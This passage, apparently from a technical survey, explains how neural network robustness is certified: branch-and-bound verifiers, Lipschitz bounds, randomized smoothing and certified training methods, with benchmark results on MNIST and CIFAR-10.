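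Verifiers are also designed to choose splits that simplify both cases. Marabou, a later verifier from the Reluplex group, scores each split as *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of neurons the split makes stable in the two cases. A split that stabilizes nine neurons in one case and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that stabilizes five in each scores about 2.3. The uneven split is worse because it leaves one case almost as hard as the original problem.

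Davis and colleagues report that lookahead helped Marabou solve up to 57% more instances. That gain, from 30 to 47, came on a benchmark based on patterns of neuron activity. The effect on ordinary MNIST robustness queries was small. Across four networks and two basic branching rules, with 500 queries per network, the change ranged from 3 fewer solved to 11 more. With lookahead, α,β-CROWN solved the same 141 MNIST queries as before, but its mean time fell from 11.34 to 8.90 seconds.

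### Cutting planes and clipping

Other recent methods improve the bound within each case by adding cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that remove false solutions from the relaxation without removing any real counterexample. The constraint Q ≤ P from the two-pixel example is a cutting plane. GCP-CROWN takes cutting planes from a mixed-integer solver and uses them in its bound propagation. BICCOS infers them from cases the search has already ruled out. For example, if the verifier has ruled out every counterexample in which neuron A is on and neuron B is off, then any remaining counterexample satisfies a ≤ b, where a and b are the neurons' binary variables. The verifier can add that inequality to all the open cases.

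*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses the splits to tighten the ranges of neurons throughout the network. Earlier verifiers usually computed these ranges once, at the start, because recomputing them for every case took too long. In one of the paper's examples, a full recomputation takes 10 seconds per case and the paper's shortcut takes 0.3 seconds.

The shortcut, relaxed clipping, shrinks the box of allowed pixel values. When P is off in the two-pixel example, x1 must be at least 0.2 below x2. Since both pixels must stay between 0.3 and 0.7, x1 is at most 0.5 and x2 is at least 0.5. In this smaller box z is never positive, so Q is off and the margin is exactly 0.05. This settles the case, which β-CROWN had left open with a lower bound of −0.05.

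When P is on, z is at least −0.2, but each pixel can still take any value from 0.3 to 0.7, so the box doesn't shrink. Complete clipping handles this case by applying the constraint directly to the range of Q's input, which becomes −0.2 to 0.4. The upper line for Q is now two-thirds of (z + 0.2), and

m ≥ 0.05 + (z + 0.2) − ⅔(z + 0.2) = 0.05 + ⅓(z + 0.2).

Since z + 0.2 can't be negative here, m ≥ 0.05. With clipping, therefore, even the worse choice of split proves the property.

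Zhou and colleagues compared these methods on the convolutional MNIST network from the β-CROWN experiments, again at radius 0.3. The times are averages over the images that each method proved robust.

| Method | Images proved robust | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 71.0% | 4.28 s |
| GCP-CROWN, cuts from a mixed-integer solver | 71.5% | 6.64 s |
| Clip-and-Verify with β-CROWN | 74.0% | 3.33 s |
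| BICCOS | 76.0% | 6.91 s |
| Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS | 76.0% | 6.39 s |
| Upper limit | 76.5% | |

With 200 images, the gap between 76.0% and 76.5% is one image. Clipping made the search faster here, but BICCOS could prove all the same results without it. Clipping helped more on other problems, including a control-system benchmark where it reduced the number of cases by 96%.

### Verifying several images together

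All of these methods verify each new image from scratch. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents BaVerLy, a verifier that shares part of the work between images with the same label. It analyses each image's perturbation set separately through the early layers, combines the resulting ranges into one set at a chosen layer, and then verifies the rest of the network once for the whole batch.

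A proof for the combined set covers every image in the batch, but a single image that isn't robust makes the proof fail for all of them. The best batch size therefore depends on the network and the radius, and BaVerLy adjusts it during the run according to how earlier batches went. To choose the layer at which to switch to the second stage, BaVerLy times a few trial verifications with different layers and uses the layer from the fastest one.

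## Certificates from Lipschitz constants and from random noise

Branch and bound can take minutes on a single image because it has to work out what individual neurons do inside the perturbation set. Two other kinds of certificate avoid that work. A Lipschitz certificate uses upper bounds on how fast the margins can change, computed once for the whole network. Randomized smoothing runs the network on thousands of noisy copies of the image, without examining its neurons. Both suit L2 balls much better than L∞ balls.

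### The margin check

Suppose that moving the image by an L2 distance of 1 can never change a certain margin by more than L. Moving it by ε then changes the margin by at most Lε, so that rival cannot win if

margin at x > L · ε.

L is a Lipschitz bound on the margin between the predicted class and a rival class. If the margin is 3 and L is 2, no perturbation smaller than 3/2 = 1.5 can make the rival class score higher. Each of the nine rival classes has its own ratio of margin to L, and the smallest ratio is the certified radius.

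Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, derive the usual value of L by following the difference between two images through the network:

1. **Weights.** Multiplying by a matrix W lengthens the difference by at most a factor ‖W‖, the spectral norm of W. The constants that the layer adds cancel out.
2. **ReLUs.** A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so it contributes a factor of 1.
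3. **The last layer.** For the margin of y over k, the final factor is the length of row y minus row k of the last matrix.

The bound is the product of these factors:

L_k = ‖W_1‖ × … × ‖W_{n−1}‖ × ‖w_y − w_k‖.

This formula doesn't depend on the image. Once a program has computed it for each of the 45 pairs of digits, certifying an image at any radius takes one run of the network and nine comparisons. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports times of milliseconds per input. Power iteration, the usual algorithm for computing spectral norms, approaches the norm from below, and an L that is too small gives false certificates. A sound certifier therefore needs a method that approaches the norm from above. Rounding errors can also produce false certificates.

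### Why the product is too large

In the two-pixel network, the product of the layers' spectral norms overestimates the Lipschitz constant. The network's margin is 0.05 + P − Q, which equals 0.25 when both pixels are 0.5. Both rows of the first weight matrix are (1, −1), so its spectral norm is 2. The last layer computes P − Q, so its norm is √2. The product is 2.83, and the certified L2 radius is 0.25/2.83 = 0.088.

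The margin actually changes fastest where only P is on, at a rate of √2, or 1.41, which is half the product. The product is too large because it assumes that a single change can get the largest possible stretch from both layers. The first layer has a norm of 2 because a change in z moves the inputs of P and Q together, but the last layer subtracts Q from P, which cancels any movement they share. Even the exact constant would certify a radius of only 0.177, although the label is safe at every radius, because the check assumes that the margin keeps falling at its steepest rate.

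Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, show that this mismatch between layers is general. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most feeds into the direction the next layer stretches most, and in practice these directions tend not to line up. In an idealised case where each layer has one dominant direction and the directions are random, every layer of ReLUs makes the product too large by a factor of about π, so with five layers of weights and four of ReLUs between them, the product is about 100 times too large. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, even for a network with two layers of weights.

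The product also has to be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, including at inputs that look nothing like digits. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, measured both effects on an ordinarily trained MNIST network with seven layers of weights. The product was 54,000. The steepest slope a search found anywhere was 140, and the steepest slopes near individual test images averaged 17. Certifying an L2 radius of 1.58 with the product requires a margin above 85,000, and the check certified none of the test images.

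It also certified none of the test images at radius 0.3 on a smaller, ordinarily trained network, although 96.9% of them withstood a PGD attack at that radius. A local bound, which covers only the perturbation set, can certify larger radii. On an MNIST network trained with a penalty on steep slopes, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) reports an average certified radius 6.14 times that from the product. But a local bound must be computed anew for every image, so the method loses much of its speed.

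### Globally robust networks

Leino and colleagues kept the product and changed the training. They give the network an eleventh output, which means "cannot certify". If the network predicts digit j, the score of the extra output is

max over k ≠ j of [f_k(x) + ε L_k],

where L_k is the bound for the margin of j over k. This is the score that the most dangerous rival would reach if its margin shrank as fast as L_k allows. If digit j still has the highest score, every margin exceeds its L_k·ε and the prediction comes with a certificate.

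Training then treats the task as ordinary classification with eleven classes, in which "cannot certify" is never the correct label. The network can reduce its error by enlarging its margins or reducing L. Doubling all the logits doesn't increase the certified radius, because it doubles L as well.

The name "globally robust" refers to a property of the whole input space. If the network applies the check at radius ε/2, two inputs within ε of each other never get different digits, though one or both may get "cannot certify". The point halfway between them lies within ε/2 of each, so if both inputs are certified, they must both have the same label as the midpoint.

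On MNIST, Leino and colleagues compared their networks with two earlier certified training methods, one using Wong and Kolter's linear bound and the other, BCP, using local Lipschitz bounds. All figures are percentages of the test set.

| Training | Clean, L2 radius 0.3 | Certified, L2 radius 0.3 | Clean, L2 radius 1.58 | Certified, L2 radius 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bound | 98.9 | 94.0 | 88.1 | 44.5 |
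| Local Lipschitz bounds (BCP) | 93.4 | 84.7 | 92.4 | 47.9 |
| Globally robust | 99.0 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 62.8 |

Each radius has its own network, so clean accuracy differs between the two. A radius of 0.3 is a mild test, because an adversary can't change a single pixel by a third of the range from black to white. At 1.58, an adversary can turn two black pixels fully white and still have some of the allowance left.

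Part of the gain came from replacing the ReLUs. The globally robust networks in the table use MinMax activations, which sort the two values in each pair of neurons and keep both, whereas a ReLU sets every negative value to zero. With ReLUs, the best certified accuracy at radius 1.58 was 51.9%, still higher than with either earlier method.

Training reduced the product from 54,000 to 2.3. A search found slopes as steep as 1.9, so the product was now close to the true constant. Near the test images, however, the steepest slopes averaged 0.8. That difference may explain some of the gap between the 62.8% of images with certificates and the 81.9% that withstood PGD.

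Leino and colleagues prove that a single Lipschitz constant for the whole input space can, in principle, certify as many images as constants fitted to each image. For any finite set of images that local constants can certify, there is a classifier that gives the same labels and certifies the same images with one global constant. Its scores grow with the distance to the nearest class boundary, so they change at the same rate everywhere. They don't prove that training can find such a classifier.

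### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier g from the original network f. To label an image x, g adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel, runs f on the noisy image, and repeats this many times. It returns the label that f outputs most often.

Earlier researchers had proved weaker guarantees for this method. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest L2 radius that the vote can justify. If f gives the winning label with probability at least p, and p is above one half, g keeps that label within

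R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, 99% of the curve lies below 2.33, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33.

The derivation considers the worst network that is consistent with the vote:

1. An adversary moves x by a vector δ of length r. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it.
2. All that is known about f is that it gives the winning label to at least a share p of the original cloud. The aim is to find the f that gives this label to the smallest share of the shifted cloud.
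3. The two clouds differ only along the direction of δ. The further a point lies in that direction, the more common it is in the shifted cloud relative to the original. The worst f therefore puts all its wrong labels at the far end, beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.
4. Along that direction the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. For a share p of the original cloud to lie on the near side, the boundary must be at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.
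5. The shift brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by r. The winning label's share is now Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

The other nine labels then share less than half of the votes, so none can win. If every other label is known to have probability at most q, the radius improves to (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). Setting q = 1 − p gives the simple formula, σΦ⁻¹(p).

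This is the margin check in a different form. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on Lipschitz networks, explains that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed probability can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the original network is. The label is safe while this score is above zero, so dividing the score by 1/σ gives a safe distance of σΦ⁻¹(p). Adding noise therefore provides a known Lipschitz bound even if the original network has no useful one.

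### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples. Their procedure first runs f on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label. It then runs f on 100,000 new copies, counts how many get that label, and calculates a lower confidence bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the true value. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the label and the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

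For σ = 0.5, the formula gives the following L2 radii on MNIST. Each guarantees an L∞ radius 1/28 as large, which is also shown.

| Lower bound p | L2 radius | Guaranteed L∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.023 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 0.042 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 | 0.055 |
| 0.99993 (all 100,000 samples agree) | 1.91 | 0.068 |

For the third row, about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies must get the same label, because the confidence bound is slightly below the observed share. At σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical length of 0.5 × 28 = 14, about twelve times the certified radius of 1.16.

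The last row gives the largest radius that can be certified with n = 100,000 samples and an error rate of α = 0.001. When all n samples agree, the best lower bound is α^(1/n), which is 0.99993 here. The radius therefore can't exceed about 3.8σ, even if f gives the same label to every possible input. More samples raise this limit only slightly. Reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 samples, and a million samples give 4.35σ.

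Certifying the customary L∞ radius of 0.1 is impractical at this noise level. It requires an L2 radius of 2.8, which is 5.6σ, and the classifier would have to assign the same class to all of about 640 million noisy samples. With 100,000 samples, σ would have to be at least 0.74. For an L∞ radius of 0.3, σ would have to be at least 2.2, more than twice the difference between black and white.

Raising σ also makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.25 had a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at L2 radius 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy fell to 44%, but the classifier could certify 12% of images at radius 3.

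The formula is valid for any f, which is why *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes smoothing as a black-box method. But a valid certificate can still be useless, because a network trained only on clean digits may label the noisy copies almost at random, which leads to tiny radii or abstentions. The original network usually needs training on noisy images, as *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes.

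### How a smoothing certificate differs from a proof

A smoothing certificate applies to g, not to the original network f. Because f may still have a counterexample very close to x, certifying g gives no guarantee if f is the one deployed. Deploying g means taking a vote over noisy samples for every prediction. Predicting a label without a certificate takes relatively few samples. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for a prediction from 100 samples, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 samples, it abstained on 1%.

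An adversary can also exploit abstention. The certificate covers the exact vote over all possible noise, but a deployed system estimates that vote from a sample. An adversary who moves the image almost as far as the certified radius may bring the vote close to a tie, and the system will then often abstain even though the exact label of g hasn't changed.

The guarantee is also statistical. With an error rate of 0.1% per image, 10,000 certificates could include ten false ones on average. More samples can reduce this risk but never remove it. A sound verifier has no such error rate, and neither does a Lipschitz check with a correct L.

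Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network, and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. Leino and colleagues timed several methods on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images. Their own check took 0.4 seconds, Wong and Kolter's linear bound took about 42 minutes, and smoothing took more than ten hours.

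### Which method to use

The Lipschitz check is the best choice for L2 certificates when one can train the network for it and needs an answer for every input as it arrives. It works poorly on an ordinary network that someone else trained. Images it leaves undecided can still go to a slower verifier, because both methods certify the same network.

Smoothing makes most sense for networks that are too large or too unusual for the other methods. In 2019 it was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet images. That advantage has since narrowed. Murray reports that recent work applies Lipschitz certificates to networks with a billion parameters. On MNIST, where networks are small, there is less reason to accept a statistical guarantee. In Leino and colleagues' comparison, smoothing certified 97.4% of test images at L2 radius 0.3, and the globally robust network certified 95.7%.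 At radius 1.58, smoothing certified 59.1% and the globally robust network certified 62.8%.

Neither method is a good default for L∞ balls. Converting the L2 radius of 1.58 gives an L∞ radius of only 0.056. Leino and colleagues found that the product of layer norms is a loose bound when computed directly for L∞, though networks built from L∞ distances avoid this problem. For an existing MNIST classifier at L∞ radius 0.1, linear bounds followed by branch and bound remain the better choice.

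## Training and designing networks that can be verified

A verifier can prove an ordinarily trained MNIST classifier robust on only a few images at the usual perturbation radii, because most images have counterexamples. Adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered by attacks, removes most of the counterexamples that attacks can find, but proving that none remain can still be infeasible.

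A network's accuracy under attack can be much higher than its certified accuracy. For *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of training methods, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a seven-layer convolutional network with more than 10 million weights against PGD attacks of radius 0.3. It classified 99.43% of clean MNIST images correctly and 93.83% under a strong attack. MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, had 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten test images and proved none of them robust. From these ten images, they roughly estimated the certified accuracy at 0%. Smaller networks are easier to verify, and β-CROWN could certify most images at the same radius on a small convolutional network.

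Certified training aims to produce a network that a verifier can prove robust. It includes a verifier's bound in the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

### A loss that covers the worst case

The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy. If M_k is the margin of the correct digit over rival k, the loss on one image is

L = log(1 + Σ exp(−M_k)),

with the sum running over the nine rivals. Robust training should use the largest value of L over the perturbation set, but computing that value is as hard as verification. Adversarial training evaluates L at the image an attack finds, so its loss can be too low. Certified training replaces each margin by a lower bound b_k that holds over the whole set:

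L_ver = log(1 + Σ exp(−b_k)).

Since L rises when a margin falls, L_ver is never below the true worst-case loss. If training raises all nine bounds from −3 to 3, L_ver drops from 5.20 to 0.37 and the verifier has proved the classifier robust for that image.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, derived their bounds from the triangle relaxation. Minimising a margin over the triangles is a linear program, and every linear program has a dual, a second problem in which any permitted solution gives a valid lower bound for the first. They used a dual solution that is not necessarily the best but can be computed in a single backward pass through the network, much like the pass that computes gradients. The resulting bound is the same as the one given by enclosing each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. Every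 step is differentiable almost everywhere, so training can adjust the weights to raise the bound.

The same bound can be used to screen incoming images. Suppose an adversary has changed a correctly classified 7 by at most ε, and the network now classifies it as a 1. No sound verifier can certify the altered image at radius ε, because the original lies within ε of it and the network classifies the original as a 7. Flagging every image that fails certification therefore catches every such attack, but also raises some false alarms.

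### Interval training

Gowal and colleagues used interval bounds in the loss instead. The two-pixel network shows one way training can make these bounds tight. Its margin is 0.05 + P − Q, with P = ReLU(z + 0.2) and Q = ReLU(z), and intervals gave a lower bound of −0.35. If training lowers the constant inside Q until Q = ReLU(z − 0.4), then Q is 0 for every image in the set because z never exceeds 0.4. The interval lower bound then rises to 0.05, which is the exact minimum margin.

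The proof now takes almost no computation, but the network has lost a neuron that might have helped it tell digits apart. Real interval training also systematically switches neurons off to make the bounds more precise.

Starting at the full radius rarely works, because the intervals in an untrained network grow so wide that the loss gives little useful guidance. Gowal and colleagues therefore used a gradual schedule:

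1. **Warm-up.** The network may first train on clean images alone for a few epochs, or passes through the training set.
2. **Ramp-up.** The radius rises from zero to its final value. Meanwhile the loss moves from the clean loss to the certified one: κL + (1 − κ)L_ver, with κ falling from 1 to 0.
3. **Fine-tuning.** Training continues at the full radius with a smaller learning rate.

The original ramp-up took hundreds of epochs. In 2021, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues shortened it by choosing smaller starting weights, adding a normalisation layer before every ReLU and penalising intervals that grew too quickly. With these changes, Mao and colleagues' MNIST runs needed 20 epochs of ramp-up and 70 in total. Training at radius 0.3 took about 43 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

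Later researchers often stopped mixing in the clean loss. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) found that, on larger datasets, interval training gave better combinations of clean and certified accuracy when it spent more time on the clean loss. In these better runs, κ, the weight on the clean loss, often ended well above zero.

### CROWN-IBP, and why tighter bounds can train worse networks

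CROWN-IBP is a compromise between intervals and linear bounds. It finds the ranges of the hidden neurons with intervals, then makes one backward pass with CROWN's lines to bound the margins. This avoids the separate backward pass that full CROWN needs for every layer. During ramp-up, the training bound shifts from one method to the other:

b = β · b_CROWN-IBP + (1 − β) · b_interval,

with β decreasing. With a shortcut that bounds the loss directly instead of every margin, a training step costs about four times as much as an ordinary one, compared with twice as much for intervals.

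*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović et al., 2022) reports that networks trained with looser interval bounds often achieved higher certified accuracy than networks trained with tighter relaxations. This is surprising because tighter bounds give a more accurate estimate of the worst case.

The proposed explanations concern how the bound behaves as the weights change. Training lowers the loss in many small steps, so it needs a loss that changes smoothly. In 2021, Sungyoon Lee and colleagues blamed a lack of smoothness. Jovanović and colleagues later pointed to discontinuity, where a tiny change in a weight can make the bound jump, and sensitivity, where the bound can react in a complicated way to changes in the weights.

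A small change to the two-pixel network produces such a jump. Let P = ReLU(z + t), where t is a trainable constant, let Q = ReLU(z + 0.2), and take c + P − Q as the margin. When t is zero or slightly above, CROWN's usual rule gives P a lower line of slope 1, and the bound on the margin is about c − 0.4. When t falls just below zero, the rule switches to slope 0 and the bound drops to c − 0.6, although the network has hardly changed. Interval bounds give c − 0.6 on both sides of zero, so they have no jump, but they are looser than CROWN's when t is zero or slightly above.

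The paradox is weaker at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues certified 57.11% of images with CROWN-IBP and 55.99% with intervals. At 8/255, they certified 32.59% with CROWN-IBP and 35.28% with intervals. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos found the same pattern when they let an automatic search choose the final value of β. The best networks at 2/255 kept a substantial share of the linear bound to the end of training, while at 8/255 the share had to fall almost to zero. This fits the explanations above, since a larger radius makes more neurons unstable and the lines can then jump more often.

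To address the paradox, Stefan Balauca and colleagues proposed Gaussian loss smoothing, which averages the loss over small random changes to the weights and so rounds off jumps like the one above. Other theoretical work has shown that networks analysed with tighter relaxations can represent more functions precisely, so tighter relaxations could help if training can find such networks. So far, intervals work better in practice. Mao and colleagues, who knew of the smoothing work, still describe the interval relaxation as the most effective one for training.

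### Making ReLUs stable

The training methods so far improve a bound on the final margin. Another approach makes the later search easier by reducing the number of unstable neurons. Branch and bound splits on these neurons, so a network with fewer of them leaves fewer cases to check.

Kai Xiao, Vincent Tjeng and colleagues developed this idea as ReLU-stability training in 2019. They kept the adversarial loss and added a penalty for each neuron:

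L_adv + w · Σ −tanh(1 + l·u),

where w sets the strength of the penalty and [l, u] is the range of the neuron's input. The product l·u is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable. Minimising the penalty pushes the product up, towards a range that lies on one side of zero. The hyperbolic tangent levels off, so a neuron that is already safely stable has little further influence. This loss doesn't bound the worst case, and the network still needs a complete verifier afterwards.

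IBP-R, a later method, uses the same product more directly by penalising the area of the triangle around each unstable ReLU, which is −l·u/2. In the original two-pixel network, the areas are 0.06 for P and 0.08 for Q. In De Palma's experiments, IBP-R certified 60.84% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, a few points behind the leading methods. At 8/255, its best published result is 27.55%, compared with about 35% for those methods, so a penalty on the relaxation seems to work best when the radius is small.

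Interval training also reduces the number of unstable neurons, even without a penalty designed to do so. Mao and colleagues ran 50 noisy copies of each image through the network to estimate how many neurons switched within the perturbation set. At MNIST radius 0.1, interval training left about a third as many unstable neurons as EDAC, a strong adversarial training method.

### Between the attack and the bound

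The adversarial loss is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and the interval loss is an upper bound. Several newer methods train with a loss meant to fall between the two.

**MTL-IBP** takes a weighted average:

(1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_ver.

MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the interval loss, with weight α on the interval loss. Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives interval training. The best α depends strongly on the radius. For MNIST, Mao and colleagues used α = 0.02 at radius 0.1 and α = 0.5 at radius 0.3. A related method, CC-IBP, averages the margins first and then computes the loss.

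**SABR** applies interval bounds to only part of the perturbation set. It runs an attack, places a small box around the image the attack found, and computes the loss from interval bounds over that box. If the box would extend outside the set, SABR moves it inwards. In the two-pixel network, an attack might find the image (0.4, 0.6). A box of half the usual radius around it has x1 between 0.3 and 0.5 and x2 between 0.5 and 0.7. Since z is never positive in this box, Q is off and the interval bound is 0.05, compared with −0.35 over the whole set. The small box gives the exact minimum in this example, but it covers only a quarter of the set and proves nothing about the rest.

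**TAPS** splits the network in two. It uses intervals to propagate the perturbation set through the early layers, which gives a box of possible hidden values. PGD then searches that box for the values that most increase the loss in the remaining layers. The intervals' overestimate of the worst-case loss partly cancels PGD's underestimate. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small box.

These losses are estimates, so a low value on a training image does not prove robustness. The proof has to come from a verifier after training, and often from a strong one. Mao and colleagues checked their CIFAR-10 networks at radius 2/255 with several verifiers. On the interval-trained network, intervals alone certified 54.22% of images and MN-BaB certified 55.99%. On the MTL-IBP network, the figures were 0.62% and 64.41%. Mixing attacks into training lets the network keep weights that give loose interval bounds,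 provided that branch and bound can still verify the network.

How strict training should be depends on the perturbation radius. Mao and colleagues measured how close each network's interval bounds came to the best possible ones, as a sign of how tightly training had constrained the weights. At small radii, networks with looser interval bounds had higher certified accuracy. At large radii, the relationship was unclear, and all the networks had fairly tight bounds. A network for MNIST at radius 0.3 evidently needs most of the constraint that interval training imposes.

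### Networks built from L∞ distances

A designer can also build robustness into the architecture. Bohang Zhang and colleagues introduced L∞-distance networks in 2021. Their neurons replace the weighted sum and ReLU with a distance:

y = max over i of |x_i − w_i| + b.

The neuron compares its input x with a stored pattern w, entry by entry, and returns the largest difference plus a constant. If each entry of x changes by at most ε, each difference changes by at most ε, and so does the largest one. For example, take a neuron with w = (1, 0), a constant of 0, and both pixels at 0.5. Its output is 0.5, and changing each pixel by up to 0.2 keeps the output between 0.3 and 0.7.

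The same limit applies to the next layer, and the next, so no logit can move by more than ε however deep the network is. Each margin can then fall by at most 2ε, and the certificate is

smallest margin at x > 2ε,

or 0.6 for a radius of 0.3. Checking it takes one run of the network. The product of layer norms, which made Lipschitz certificates so loose on ordinary networks, is exactly 1 here.

L∞-distance networks are hard to train because each neuron's output depends only on the input that differs most from the stored pattern, so the gradient reaches only one of its weights at a time. Zhang and colleagues worked around this by starting with a softer distance that depends on all the inputs and gradually making it approach the L∞ distance. SortNet, a successor, sorts the absolute values of each neuron's shifted inputs and takes their weighted sum. It keeps the Lipschitz guarantee as long as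 the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1.

In De Palma's comparison on CIFAR-10, SortNet certifies 40.39% of images at radius 8/255, about five percentage points more than the best ReLU networks, with similar clean accuracy. At 2/255, it certifies 56.94%, compared with 64.60% for the best ReLU network, and its clean accuracy is almost 14 points lower. SortNet's design builds in the guarantee at every radius, but it also restricts which functions the network can learn.

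### The best results on MNIST

The next table compares networks at the two usual L∞ radii. Better results have since replaced the rows marked "history". The 2017 network is the one that Tjeng and colleagues verified completely. The other 2024 rows with MN-BaB come from Mao and colleagues, who retuned every method, and the 2026 rows come from Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos.

| Radius | Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier | Year |
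|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Linear bound (history) | 98.11% | 95.62% | Mixed-integer | 2017 |
| 0.1 | Intervals (history) | 98.84% | 97.95% | Intervals | 2021 |
| 0.1 | MTL-IBP, original settings | 99.25% | 98.38% | OVAL | 2024 |
| 0.1 | Intervals | 98.87% | 98.26% | MN-BaB | 2024 |
| 0.1 | CROWN-IBP | 98.94% | 98.21% | MN-BaB | 2024 |
| 0.1 | SABR | 99.08% | 98.40% | MN-BaB | 2024 |
| 0.1 | MTL-IBP | 99.18% | 98.37% | MN-BaB | 2024 |
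| 0.1 | TAPS | 99.16% | **98.52%** | MN-BaB | 2024 |
| 0.3 | Intervals (history) | 97.67% | 93.10% | Intervals | 2021 |
| 0.3 | MTL-IBP, original settings | 98.80% | 93.62% | OVAL | 2024 |
| 0.3 | CROWN-IBP | 98.48% | 93.90% | MN-BaB | 2024 |
| 0.3 | TAPS | 98.56% | 93.95% | MN-BaB | 2024 |
| 0.3 | SABR | 98.75% | 93.55% | α,β-CROWN | 2026 |
| 0.3 | MTL-IBP | 98.66% | 93.73% | α,β-CROWN | 2026 |
| 0.3 | Intervals | 98.52% | **94.00%** | α,β-CROWN | 2026 |

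Plain interval training, the oldest method that is still competitive, has the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.3. Its lead over TAPS is five images in 10,000, which is within the variation between training runs. The 2026 verifier had 300 seconds per image, compared with 1,000 in 2024, so a longer run might raise the 2026 figures slightly.

Careful tuning accounts for much of the progress since 2021. When Mao and colleagues ran interval training at radius 0.3 with the published settings, their code gave 93.18%, close to the original 93.10%. New settings raised it to 93.80%. They caution that the effect of tuning can't be cleanly separated from that of their corrected normalisation layers, which made some of the new settings possible elsewhere in the benchmark. Both groups chose their settings using the test images, as is common in the field, so the figures are probably slightly too high.

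Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tried 300 configurations of each training method and kept those that no other configuration beat on both clean and certified accuracy. On MNIST, plain interval training, SABR and MTL-IBP reached nearly the same combinations of the two accuracies. They conclude that interval-based training has probably reached a performance barrier on this benchmark.

Further gains in certified accuracy would have to come mostly from a different network rather than a better verifier. At radius 0.1, a network trained with TAPS classified 98.58% of images correctly under attack, so even a perfect verifier could certify at most six more images than MN-BaB did. At radius 0.3, it could certify at most 71 more.

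The methods also fail on the same digits. Mao and colleagues counted how many of their six certified networks succeeded on each test image at radius 0.3. All six succeeded on 9,180 images, and all six failed on 452. If the networks had failed independently, there would be practically no images on which all six failed. Some of these digits may be ambiguous within such a large perturbation set, and others may only be hard for interval-based training, but the counts alone don't show which are which.

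### The price in clean accuracy

Training for certificates usually lowers a network's accuracy on unaltered images. The table gives these accuracies from Mao and colleagues, who used the same basic architecture throughout.

| Dataset and L∞ radius | Ordinary training | Training against PGD | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.47% | 99.18% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.43% | 98.74% |
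| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 78.82% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.71% | 54.28% |

Training a network to be verifiably robust lowers its accuracy on unperturbed MNIST images by less than one percentage point, even at a radius of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the loss is 37 points at a radius of 8/255, about a tenth as large. Making the network resistant to attacks accounts for about 13 of those points, and making it verifiable accounts for the other 24.

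MNIST is cheap because rounding restores its black and white pixels, which make up most of each image. A network can do this rounding before anything else, and two ReLUs per pixel are enough at radius 0.3:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(0.7 − x)/0.4).

At radius 0.3, a black pixel can range from 0 to 0.3 and a white pixel from 0.7 to 1. The formula returns 0 throughout the first range and 1 throughout the second. Neither ReLU switches within these ranges, and even interval bounds are exact. The rest of the network then receives the pixel's original value with no uncertainty. Only the grey pixels at the edges of strokes still vary, and some of them can move most of the way from black to white.

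CIFAR-10 has no such gap. Its colours take values across the whole range, so no fixed threshold can remove the perturbation without also removing detail that the classifier needs. The uncertainty reaches the later layers, where interval training can control it only by shrinking weights and switching neurons off, which leaves less capacity for telling a cat from a dog. Classifying MNIST digits takes less capacity, so a large network can lose some and still do it well.

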